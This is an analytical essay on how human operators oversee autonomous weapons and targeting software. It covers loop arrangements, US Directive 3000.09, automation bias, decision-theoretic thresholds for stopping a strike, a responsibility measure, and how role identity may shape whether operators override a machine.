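# Role Identity and Compliance Among Human Overseers of Autonomous Weapons

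## Overseeing an autonomous weapon: the job and the terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some guns that defend ships against missiles have worked this way since 1980. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that much of the newer automation in targeting comes from decision-support systems, software that proposes or labels targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person. Overseers, or operators, are the people militaries assign to approve, monitor or stop what either kind of system does.

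Human oversight of an autonomous weapon assumes that operators will step in when they think the machine has the wrong target. Whether they do probably depends in part on their role identity, meaning how they see themselves in the role and the standards of conduct they attach to it. In the United States, the occupation is still taking shape. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had until 4 December 2026 to direct the armed services on career fields for robotics.

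In a hypothetical case, an operator in a command post is watching drone video of a man on a farm track. The targeting software has marked the man as a fighter with a rifle and submitted a strike for approval. The operator thinks the rifle looks more like a spade. In about twenty seconds the man will reach a house with other people in it, and the chance to strike will be gone.

### In the loop, on the loop, and limits before launch

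Writers on autonomous weapons describe the operator's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The political scientist Ingvild Bode sets out the usual distinctions between these positions in the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025).

An operator in the loop has to approve a strike before it happens. The man on the farm track is one such case. The typical example is an AI targeting list, where software searches surveillance data for possible targets and a person reviews them. US forces used AI in striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to a sworn Pentagon declaration described in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The operator sees what the software displays and any other material there is time to open. Bode warns that the output of such systems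 lacks the context a person normally needs to understand human behaviour. It might not show, for instance, that it is planting season. The operator still decides on each target and can stop a strike by withholding approval.

When a person is on the loop, the machine acts unless the person stops it. Air defence batteries in automatic mode work this way, as does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down incoming missiles. According to Sari, the Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. Operators of air defence systems mostly see symbols for objects in the air, with their speed, height and heading, but no picture of who is inside. Their main decision is the early one to put the system in automatic mode. After that, they have what Bode calls a "time-restricted veto", which may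 last a few seconds against a fast missile.

In the remaining arrangement, the operator controls the weapon only by setting limits before launch. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The operator has prior intelligence about the area and chooses the type of target, the search area and whether to launch. The weapon then finds the specific radar. Unless the weapon has a data link and a way to call off the attack, the operator cannot stop it after launch. Writers often call this "out of the loop" or "off the loop", although a person has made several decisions that shape the attack. A weapon can also move from one arrangement to another in flight. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage, though operators of such weapons usually do give approval.

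The effect of the operator's doubt about the spade depends on the arrangement. In the loop, an operator who freezes for twenty seconds spares the man. On the loop, the same freeze kills him, because the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator could only set limits before launch, nobody is looking at the man when the weapon detects him, so the doubt about the spade never arises. The operator would have needed to consider, hours earlier, whether farmers with long tools work in that area.

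Loop language can therefore mislead. An article in War on the Rocks argues that it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have, and that the person's real contribution is to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. Bode, by contrast, objects that a person at the end of a machine process may be "ornamental", there to reassure everybody else, with little effect on what gets hit. Both criticisms seem right about some systems. Knowing that a human is in the loop does not tell us how much that person can see or how long they have.

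### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with an operator on the loop, which the Department calls operator-supervised. These weapons can attack without the operator's permission, but the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

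A semi-autonomous weapon is intended by the Department to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So an operator who sends a munition to look for any radar of a certain type has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) places the human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised weapons, and out of the loop for fully autonomous weapons.

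The word "intends" makes the category depend on planned use as well as on what the hardware can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy alone, although they could act with full autonomy. A commander could therefore change the rule that keeps the operator of such a weapon in the loop.

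The central requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department has never fixed what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, US officials called the term flexible and explained that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Research Service adds that human judgment here means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. An operator could meet that standard without ever seeing the person the weapon strikes.

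The directive also requires the armed services to train operators in a system's capabilities and limits, and to give them an interface with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the Department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of this gives operators a rule for the twenty seconds on the farm track. They must work out for themselves, or learn from their unit, how strong a doubt has to be before they press the button.

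The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that only produces a target list appears to fall outside it, even though an operator can have the same doubt when using that software. Some legislators want to close this gap, and the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive also exempts some weapons from the approval that senior officials must otherwise give before development and again before fielding, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other materiel. Autonomous weapons meant to attack people still need this approval, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

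The definitions and requirements given here are those of the January 2023 directive, and a newer version may differ. The 2023 text replaced the 2012 original, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that it revised the policy without radically changing it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline. Sari, who was checking references in August 2026, still used the 2023 text, and Vincent's December account of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention the directive.

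Congress has been working on the same wording. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, which is a stronger requirement than designing weapons that allow them to exercise it. Systems would also have to give operators a way to intervene or terminate, and record how they selected targets. These records would help anyone studying what operators do when they have doubts. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft.

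Officials do not always describe the existing policy accurately. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase, and it permits weapons that select and engage targets with no further operator input.

Other governments use different wording. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. These phrases imply different degrees of control, but none specifies when an operator should object.

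### Compliance, deference and obedience

Suppose the operator on the farm track approves the strike. At least three explanations are possible, and the approval record would look the same for all of them.

The operator may still believe that the man is holding a spade and approve anyway. Compliance means letting the machine's choice stand against one's own judgement. Perhaps the operator thinks that objecting is somebody else's job, or does not want to be the one who lost a target.

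The operator may instead have changed their mind. The software may have followed the man for an hour through several cameras, and it may have been right about rifles more often than the operator has, so the operator concludes that the object is probably a rifle. This is deference, which means accepting the machine's choice because one judges that it is more likely to be right. Deference can be reasonable, since an operator who never deferred would lose the benefit of whatever the machine does better than people.

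In the last version, a superior officer on the line orders the operator to approve, and the operator does so because of the order. This is obedience to a person, which is a separate problem from trust in software because the law sometimes requires a soldier to refuse an order. The two can be hard to distinguish, since the superior may be relying on the same mark on the same screen. In that case the officer defers to the machine, the operator obeys the officer, and the machine's error gets past both of them unchecked.

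All three contrast with an override, in which the operator rejects, changes or halts what the machine proposes or is doing.

To separate deference, compliance and obedience, researchers have to record more than the final decision. One way is to ask operators what they see before and after the machine's mark appears, then record what they do. An operator who changes their answer from "spade" to "rifle" and approves has deferred. One who still answers "spade" but approves has complied, or has obeyed if an order was given, which researchers can test by running the same task with and without the order. Researchers who record only how often people go along with a machine cannot distinguish compliance from deference. The distinction matters for remedies because better information about the software's error rate might help an operator who defers too readily, but would do little for one who already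 believes the machine is wrong.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Bode describes it as trusting the system's output more than one's own critical thinking. Citing earlier research, Bode adds that the tendency grows under the pressure and stress typical of war. Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, as when the operator accepts "rifle" without looking hard at the video. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when a child walks into the frame, the software does not flag the child, and the operator does not notice. These labels fit a little awkwardly when the operator is on the loop, because following a wrong output then means not intervening.

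Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. An operator who saw the software misidentify a shepherd as a fighter might reject its next ten identifications, even if nine of them are correct.

Both definitions depend on how much reliance the software's accuracy justifies, which the rate of agreement alone does not show. Suppose the software marks 100 people and is right about 90. An operator who approves every mark agrees with a fairly accurate machine and has ten wrong people struck. A second operator rejects 40 marks, including nine of the ten wrong ones, which spares nine people but also loses 31 valid targets. Someone who thinks only of hit rates would call the second operator averse to algorithms, while someone who gives heavy weight to killing the wrong person might call the same conduct good oversight. An experimenter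 who labels behaviour as bias has taken a position on how to weigh wrongful strikes against missed targets, often without stating it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Almost nobody has directly studied operators of autonomous weapons while they were deciding whether to stop an attack on a person, so the case has to rest on four related kinds of evidence.

Experiments with soldiers and cadets provide the best evidence about causes, because the researcher controls when the machine is wrong and can vary one thing at a time. But participants know that nobody will die, and cadets have not spent years in a unit. The tasks usually resemble decision support, with the participant accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

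Studies of drone crews examine real killing by people who do the job for a living. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft typically watches a person on video, sometimes for hours, and fires at a target that people selected. The crews' distress and sense of responsibility show how killing at a distance affects operators, but not how those feelings would change if software picked the target.

Accident inquiries provide the closest evidence to real oversight of autonomous weapons, since some concern air defence systems in automatic mode, which meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon. Investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what was on the screen. However, an operator who quietly stops a wrong engagement prompts no inquiry, so these cases cannot show how often oversight works. The targets are also aircraft and missiles, and operators may treat a symbol on a radar display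 differently from a man on a farm track.

Operators' accounts to journalists or researchers are often the only source on how people use AI targeting lists in war. The operators who talk are self-selected, usually speak anonymously and after the fact, and may have reasons to excuse themselves or accuse their commanders.

Most of this material concerns decision-support systems or remotely piloted aircraft, which require a person to act before anyone is killed. The overseer of an autonomous weapon must instead act to prevent a death, usually with less time and a poorer view. If operators go along with a machine they doubt even when a strike needs their approval, it is reasonable to expect at least as much compliance from operators on the loop, where going along takes no effort. This inference could be wrong, because an operator whose only task is to stop the weapon might watch for errors more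 closely than one who has a list of targets to get through. Findings about approving or rejecting single targets barely apply to weapons that nobody can recall after launch. For those weapons, the useful evidence would be about how people set the limits beforehand.

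## When an operator's doubt should stop a strike

Approving a strike despite a doubt is not in itself a failure, because deferring to the machine can be reasonable. How much weight a doubt deserves depends on the machine's record and on what the operator can see. Whether the doubt should stop the strike also depends on how much worse it is to kill the wrong person than to miss a target.

### What an objection is worth

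In an invented example, 90% of the targets that a machine nominates are lawful. The operator judges each one independently and is right 80% of the time, for lawful and unlawful targets alike.

Out of 100 nominations, 90 are lawful and 10 are not. The operator wrongly objects to 18 of the 90 and rightly objects to 8 of the 10, for a total of 26 objections. So when the operator objects, the chance that the target is lawful falls from 90% to about 69% (18/26). The target is still probably lawful, even though the operator judges four out of five targets correctly, because lawful targets far outnumber unlawful ones.

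The operator may still be right to stop the strike, even though most of the targets are valid. Stopping all 26 strikes would spare 8 people and give up 18 valid targets, or 2.25 targets for each wrongful killing avoided. Striking despite the objection is justified only if a wrongful killing is less than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target. Many people would put the ratio well above that for the man on the farm track. The ratio might be below one for a ship's crew with a missile coming at them, because failing to stop it could kill everyone aboard.

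*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why "probably lawful" is not enough. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three. Likewise, an operator who approves a strike only because the object is probably a rifle has ignored what happens if it is a spade.

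Now suppose that 98% of the nominations are lawful and the operator is no more accurate than before. The operator's objection is then a much weaker reason to stop. The chance that the target is lawful is still about 92% after the objection, so stopping is the better choice only if a wrongful killing is more than about 12 times as bad as a missed target.

An operator who objects to a target should stop the strike if a wrongful killing is worse than a certain number of missed targets. That number, the break-even ratio, is the odds that a nominated target is lawful divided by the strength of the objection, meaning how many times more often the operator objects to unlawful targets than to lawful ones. In the first case, the odds are 9 to 1 and the operator objects to 80% of unlawful targets and 20% of lawful ones, so the strength is 4 and the break-even ratio is 2.25. The table applies the rule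 to an operator who is right 80% of the time.

| Nominations that are lawful | Chance lawful after an objection | Break-even ratio after an objection | Break-even ratio after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 69% | 2.25 | 36 |
| 98% | 92% | 12.25 | 196 |

Choosing the right row is harder than the arithmetic. A machine might be right about 98% of its nominations overall but only 70% of those that involve men carrying long objects near farmland. On the farm track the operator should use the 70% row, but probably knows the overall figure at most. Doubts also vary in strength. An operator who clearly sees a spade's blade has much stronger evidence than the 80% look in the example, and a vague unease may be weaker evidence.

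The example also assumes that stopping the strike means losing the target. If the operator can hold fire and look again, the operator loses less by stopping, so a weaker doubt is enough to justify it.

Engineers have a standard version of this calculation in signal detection theory, which describes how people and devices tell real targets ("signals") from things that resemble them ("noise"). Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the formula for someone working with an automated classifier. The person should treat an object as a target if their own evidence favours "target" by a factor greater than

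(1 − P)/P × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN).

P is the probability that the object is a target, given the classifier's output. The V terms are the values of the four possible results: correctly leaving a non-target alone (TN), hitting a non-target (FP), hitting a target (TP) and missing a target (FN). The second fraction is thus the harm of a wrongful killing divided by the harm of a missed target. If P is 0.9 and the operator's objection cuts the odds that the object is a target to a quarter of their previous value, the formula gives the same break-even ratio of 2.25.

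### Whether the operator knows anything the machine does not

In the 90% case, if a wrongful killing is less than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target, the best policy is to strike regardless of what the operator thinks. If it is more than 36 times as bad, the best policy is not to strike, even when the operator agrees with the machine. The operator's review can improve the decision only if the harm ratio falls between those two figures.

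Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a way to measure this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They compare the best results achievable from the machine's output alone with the best achievable from that output and the human's judgements together. The difference is what the human adds. If a wrongful killing is five times as bad as a missed target, striking all 100 nominations results in 10 wrongful killings, which are as bad as 50 missed targets. Stopping whenever the operator objects results in 2 wrongful killings and 18 missed targets, which together are as bad as 28 missed targets. The operator's judgements therefore prevent harm equal to 22 missed targets per 100 nominations. If a wrongful killing were only twice as bad as a missed target, those judgements would add nothing.

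An operator who always approves adds nothing at any ratio, because approvals that never vary carry no information about which targets are lawful. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a similar point from the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force", however much formal control the operator has.

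Even an operator who objects may add little. The 80% figure assumed that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. That is unlikely if both rely on the same video, because the unlawful targets on the list are the ones whose images the machine misclassified, and a person will misjudge many of those images too. Suppose that the operator still objects to 20% of the lawful targets but now catches only 40% of the unlawful ones. An objection then lowers the chance that the target is lawful to about 82%, and the break-even ratio rises to 4.5. If the operator catches only 20% of the unlawful targets, objections are equally common for both kinds and the chance stays at 90%. Such an operator might look vigilant for objecting to one nomination in five, but the objections don't help distinguish unlawful targets from lawful ones.

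A test on randomly chosen images could therefore badly overstate an operator's value, which depends on how accurately the operator judges the cases the machine got wrong.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much independence can matter. In their medical illustration, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two flags based on separate evidence mean an 83.1% chance. But if the system mostly summarises an X-ray that the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost nothing. Amin and colleagues measure this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. For an operator checking a machine, the relevant measure is the share of the operator's evidence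 that the machine has already used.

People tend to treat sources that share evidence as if they were independent. Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments on this error, known as "correlation neglect". In the targeting example, an operator who studies the machine's own video and agrees with it may conclude that the target is 97% likely to be lawful. That would be correct if the operator's judgment were independent, but if the operator shares all the machine's errors, the true figure is still 90%. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, this double counting can leave a person worse off with AI advice than without it, even when the advice is informative.

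An operator watching the same video as the software can still add information the software may lack, such as the fact that it is planting season. A second sensor would help more, and so would having operators record their own view before the machine's label appears, since someone who has already read "rifle" is probably no longer judging the video independently.

Guo and colleagues list many studies in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. In the researchers' own online experiment, an AI model helped people more when it contained more information that was missing from their judgements. These tasks were civilian, but the logic isn't specific to civilian work.

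### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

Governments often promise that people will keep meaningful control of weapons, which raises the question of how to measure people's share of that control. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of causal responsibility, the human's contribution to what happens, and apply it to an autonomous weapon. The measure does not cover blame or what makes operators feel responsible.

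The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. In general, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. Douer and Meyer's formula for the weapon is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Z is the final action (engage or don't engage) and Y is the machine's classification of the object. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the classification, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is the share of uncertainty in the final action that the automation does not explain. The full model also accounts for everything the automation sensed and inferred in reaching its classification.

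Suppose a machine flags half of the objects it detects as targets. An operator who copies it every time scores 0, because the classification determines the action. Another operator reverses the machine at random 10% of the time. This operator still engages half of all objects, so H(Z) is one bit. Given the classification, there is a 90% chance of one action and a 10% chance of the other, which gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The operator therefore scores about 0.47, nearly half the maximum, just for these random reversals.

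If the machine was right about 90% of the objects, flagged and unflagged alike, the random reversals reduce accuracy to 82%. An operator who instead reverses only the 10% of classifications that are wrong raises accuracy to 100%, but also scores 0.47. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score of 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the machine still determines the action. The score therefore measures how much influence the operator has, but not whether that influence is good.

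Douer and Meyer found the same gap between influence and quality in an experiment with 60 students. The students judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group, as if inspecting factory parts for defects, with help from an automated classifier. One group had a hard version of the task and, for part of the session, a classifier much better than they were. If they had used it optimally, their share of responsibility would have been 12%, but it was 46%. They relied too much on their own judgement and did worse than the classifier would have done alone. No lives were at stake, but the students' high share of responsibility did not mean good oversight.

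A low score does not necessarily mean that the operator is useless, because the measure averages over all decisions and gives no extra weight to disastrous ones. If a machine flags half of all objects, an operator who reverses one decision in a thousand scores about 0.01. That one reversal could justify the operator's whole career if it prevents an attack on an airliner.

The model is good at predicting how much influence a sensible operator would have. Douer and Meyer calculate that the operator's share drops below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. They conclude that demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because people have a significant share only when they contribute something the machine lacks. They also expect future weapons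 to outperform people at distinguishing combatants from non-combatants.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is and observes something uncorrelated with what the machine observes, such as a visual image when the machine uses electromagnetic signatures. The model also ignores time, so it can give the same score to an operator in the loop and one on the loop. These jobs are very different on the farm track, where the man survives if an operator in the loop freezes but dies if an operator on the loop does.

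The main results also assume that the operator and the weapon's designers agree about how bad each mistake is. In Douer and Meyer's numerical illustration, hitting a non-target is only two-thirds as bad as missing a target. They report similar conclusions for other values, as long as both sides share them. But with a machine three times as good as the operator, the operator's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once strong disagreement makes the two sides' thresholds for engaging differ by more than a factor of ten. So an operator who thinks wrongful killing is far worse than the designers did has good reason to override the machine, even if it identifies targets more accurately.

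### The objection to weighing lives as costs

Many people think it is wrong to treat a decision to kill as a matter of expected costs. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because their algorithms "reduce people to data points". This objection is to how the decision is made, and in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the report says the problem would remain even if the weapons made no errors. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) draws on the history of systematic killing to dispute the claim that precise, unemotional violence is morally better. A formula for deciding when to override a strike seems open to much the same objection.

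These are arguments against fielding such weapons, and the arithmetic above does not refute them. They are less help to an operator who already has on the screen a man the system has marked as a target. The operator must allow or prevent the strike despite some doubt, and any consistent policy for doing so implies a confidence threshold. Requiring 90% confidence means treating a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed target. Approving every strike in the 90% example, including those the operator objects to, makes sense only if a wrongful killing is at most 2.25 times as bad. A policy implies such a ratio even if nobody chose it or thought about it.

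A flat rule against killing the innocent would still have to deal with uncertainty. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that an absolute prohibition can do this in only three ways. It can forbid any action that has some chance of breaking the rule, which would rule out practically every strike. It can apply only when the violation is certain, which means it would almost never apply. Or it can set a threshold of acceptable risk.

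A threshold for the risk of each strike doesn't limit the risk that accumulates over many strikes. In the 90% example, a strike the operator has independently agreed to still has a 2.7% chance of being unlawful, which a rule might accept. After 100 such strikes, the chance of at least one wrongful killing is about 94%, so the campaign is almost certain to do what the rule forbids even though each strike was permissible. Huemer raises the same problem for criminal trials, since any system that convicts on less than certainty will sometimes punish innocent people.

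Some philosophers prohibit only intentional harm to the innocent, so a pilot who bombs a depot, foreseeing but not intending civilian deaths, does not break the rule. This distinction doesn't help an operator who is unsure whether a man on a farm track is a fighter, because anyone who approves the strike intends to kill him.

Even philosophers who give dignity or rights a central place have had to allow for some risk. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* introduces "morally insignificant risk" so that people who believe persons have a value beyond any price can still act. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney raises another difficulty, that a threshold can look arbitrary, with no clear reason to choose 95% over 94%. Weighing the two mistakes against each other at least provides a basis for choosing the number.

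The philosopher Seth Lazar rejects the idea that the best outcome always settles what is right, but he thinks decision theory is compatible with taking rights seriously. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) compares a "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard for killing with an approach based on decision theory, and finds "insurmountable obstacles" to the first. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* explains that the numbers in decision theory measure how strong the reasons for and against an outcome are, and don't have to measure welfare. The figure for a wrongful killing can therefore include the violation of the victim's rights as well as the loss of a life. Lazar does reject the most familiar argument for maximising expected value, that it works out best in the long run, because good results on average do not justify wronging someone now. This is a problem for anyone who defends an override policy only by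 counting deaths per hundred strikes.

The reply to the objection shows only that any policy on doubt must trade one mistake against the other, not that operators should think of the people on their screens as entries in a calculation. Lazar and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both distinguish a standard for judging which choice is right from a procedure for making it. A military could use the calculation to decide how strong a doubt must be to stop a strike, then train operators to recognise doubts of that strength.

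## How a military role tells operators what their job is

A military can calculate how much doubt should be enough to stop a strike, but that threshold matters only if operators think stopping strikes is part of their job. If two operators are equally sure that a man on a farm track is holding a spade, one may stop the strike because they think the job is to catch the software's mistakes, while the other lets it proceed because they think the job is to keep strikes moving.

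Sociologists have studied how roles shape conduct since the 1960s, in work known as identity theory. They have mostly studied civilians, such as spouses and students, so applying the theory to operators involves some guesswork.

### Standards, salience and commitment

A role is the set of expectations that people attach to a position, such as teacher or sentry. A role identity is how the person in that position interprets those expectations. Stets and Burke, in *A Sociological Approach to Self and Identity*, quote McCall and Simmons's definition of it as the character and role a person "devises for himself as an occupant of a particular social position". Part of a role identity is conventional, because operators learn what they are supposed to do from manuals, instructors and the rest of the crew. The rest is personal, so an operator who grew up on a farm may feel a particular duty to speak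 up about spades.

Peter Burke models a role identity as a control loop, like a thermostat. A person has a standard, which is a set of beliefs about what they are like in the role, and compares it with their perception of how they are acting now. That perception comes partly from watching themselves and partly from guessing what others think of them. If it doesn't match the standard, they change their behaviour until it does. A woman who sees herself as strong, and notices that others treat her as weak, will act more forcefully until they stop treating her that way. Stets and Serpe add in *Identity Theory* that a mismatch feels bad, and that people do most of this without thinking unless the gap is large.

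Sometimes people can't close the gap by changing their behaviour, and their standard changes instead. Burke followed newly married couples for three years, asking each spouse how much of the housework and other tasks they thought they should do and having them keep diaries of what they did. When the two differed, people's behaviour moved towards their standard, and their standard moved more slowly towards their behaviour.

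Everyone has several identities, and not all of them affect a given decision. The sociologist Sheldon Stryker defined an identity's salience as how likely a person is to act on it across different situations. Stets and Serpe's example is a man who mentions in a professional talk that he has become a grandfather. Salience is different from how much the person values the identity. An operator might care more about being a parent than about being an airman, but still act as an airman for a whole shift.

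Stryker defines commitment as the number and depth of the relationships that depend on having an identity. Burke uses the word for how hard someone works to keep their conduct in line with their standard. The two kinds of commitment tend to go together. Stets and Burke describe a study by Callero in which blood donors with more relationships based on giving blood had a more salient donor identity, and those with a more salient identity gave more blood. An operator who lives and deploys with one unit has many relationships that depend on being a good member of it.

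### One decision on the farm track

Suppose the operator's standard is "I don't approve a strike on anyone I haven't identified myself". The software marks the man, and the operator reaches for the approve button out of habit, then sees the spade. The operator is about to break this standard and feels uncomfortable.

An operator can end the discomfort by withholding approval or by changing how they see the situation. They might stare at the video until the object seems more like a rifle, or decide that an hour of tracking by the software counts as identifying someone. Either would remove the mismatch without stopping the strike. Stets and Burke cite a finding that people tend to change their behaviour when the threatened identity is a work role, and their thinking when it is an intimate one such as family. It is hard to predict from this what a military crew would do, because a crew is a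 workplace but can also feel like a family.

Operators who reinterpret a situation to escape discomfort also complicate the test that separates deference from compliance, in which researchers ask them what they see before and after the machine's mark appears. An operator who switches from "spade" to "rifle" for this reason would count as having deferred, even if the software's record had nothing to do with the switch. Researchers could check for this by varying the software's accuracy and telling operators how accurate it is. People who defer for good reasons should change their answers less often when the software is poor.

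Operators get lopsided feedback. The commander and the crew can praise an approval or complain about a delay, and the operator's sense of doing the job well depends partly on what they seem to think. The man on the track can't complain, and if nobody visits the site afterwards, the operator may never learn about the spade and will have only the crew's good opinion to go on.

The same standard could fail completely for an operator on the loop, who approves nothing and so can watch the weapon fire at the man without breaking a rule about approving strikes. It would prompt an override only if it covered what the operator allows, as in "nobody gets hit on my watch unless I would have hit them". A military that moves experienced operators from in the loop to on the loop might therefore lose a check it thought it had, even if the operators are as conscientious as before.

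Standards can also weaken. In a laboratory simulation of a workplace, Stets found that people who were repeatedly paid unfairly reacted less and less strongly, and suggested that they had adjusted their standards to match what they were getting, though they may just have got used to it. An operator under pressure might approve ten strikes despite doubts and feel bad about only the first few. By the eleventh, the operator may see the job as checking that there is a mark rather than identifying the target.

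### Four versions of the job

The control loop does not determine what the standard is. An operator could plausibly hold any of the four below, each listed with what identity theory would predict on the farm track. Nobody has observed operators sorted in this way.

An operator who sees the job as executing the mission will experience the doubt mainly as a delay. In twenty seconds the man will be in the house and the target will be lost, which counts as failing, so this operator will probably approve the strike. But if the commander said the mission was to keep the village on the government's side, killing a farmer is also a failure, and the same operator has a reason to hold fire.

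An operator who sees the job as protecting comrades will decide mainly by where those comrades are. If a patrol is resting behind the next wall, the operator will want to strike at even a possible rifle. If there are no friendly troops for miles, the operator has no strong reason either to strike or to object to a strike. The same person might be the quickest of the four to stop an air defence battery that is tracking what could be a friendly aircraft.

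An operator who sees the job as being accountable for the lawful use of force asks whether they could justify a strike afterwards. If the software marks a man as a target but the operator has seen him with a spade, the software's marking seems a weak justification, so the operator withholds approval or asks for another look. An operator on the loop, where the weapon fires unless someone intervenes, stops it if there is time. Advocates of human control seem to have this kind of operator in mind. But even this role identity can go wrong if the operator comes to think that accountability means having the right forms and a lawyer's approval on file.

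An operator who sees the job as monitoring equipment checks whether the video link is stable, the sensors agree and the software is running normally. None of these checks catches a mislabelled spade, so the operator lets the strike go ahead and perhaps reports the error later. The same operator, who may be excellent at the job as they understand it, would halt a strike on an obviously valid target if the tracking box started jumping around the screen.

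Three of these operators in effect weigh the harm of a wrongful killing against the harm of a missed target, each using a different ratio. The equipment monitor doesn't weigh those harms at all, so telling that operator the correct ratio would change nothing.

Stets and Burke describe a related difference among parents. Some judged themselves mostly by concrete tasks, such as whether the child had made the bed, and others by broader aims, such as raising a child who thinks critically. Parents with well-developed broader aims could adjust the daily tasks to serve them, and they reported less stress. An operator who judges a shift by the number of targets processed is like the parents who focused on tasks, while an operator with a broader aim, such as not killing farmers, has a reason to let the queue grow.

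Most operators probably hold several of these standards at once. In *Relationships Among Multiple Identities*, Burke (2001) expects distress when two active identities require opposite conduct, because acting on one worsens the mismatch with the other. Burke expects some mixture of three changes to follow: one or both standards shift, one identity becomes less salient, or the person avoids situations that bring out both. An operator who wants both to protect comrades and to be accountable for using force lawfully might request a transfer. An easier way to avoid the conflict would be to stop looking closely at the video.

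How an organisation defines the operator's position may affect whether carrying out a strike and questioning it feel like one job. Burke studied four-person problem-solving groups, comparing how much each member led on the task with how much they looked after the group's feelings. The two kinds of leadership were positively correlated in the member who held the coordinator's position, but largely unrelated in the other members. By analogy, if a unit formally makes one person responsible for both carrying out a strike and questioning it, that operator might see questioning as part of doing the strike well. This is a large extrapolation from small discussion groups.

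### Obedience and engaged followership

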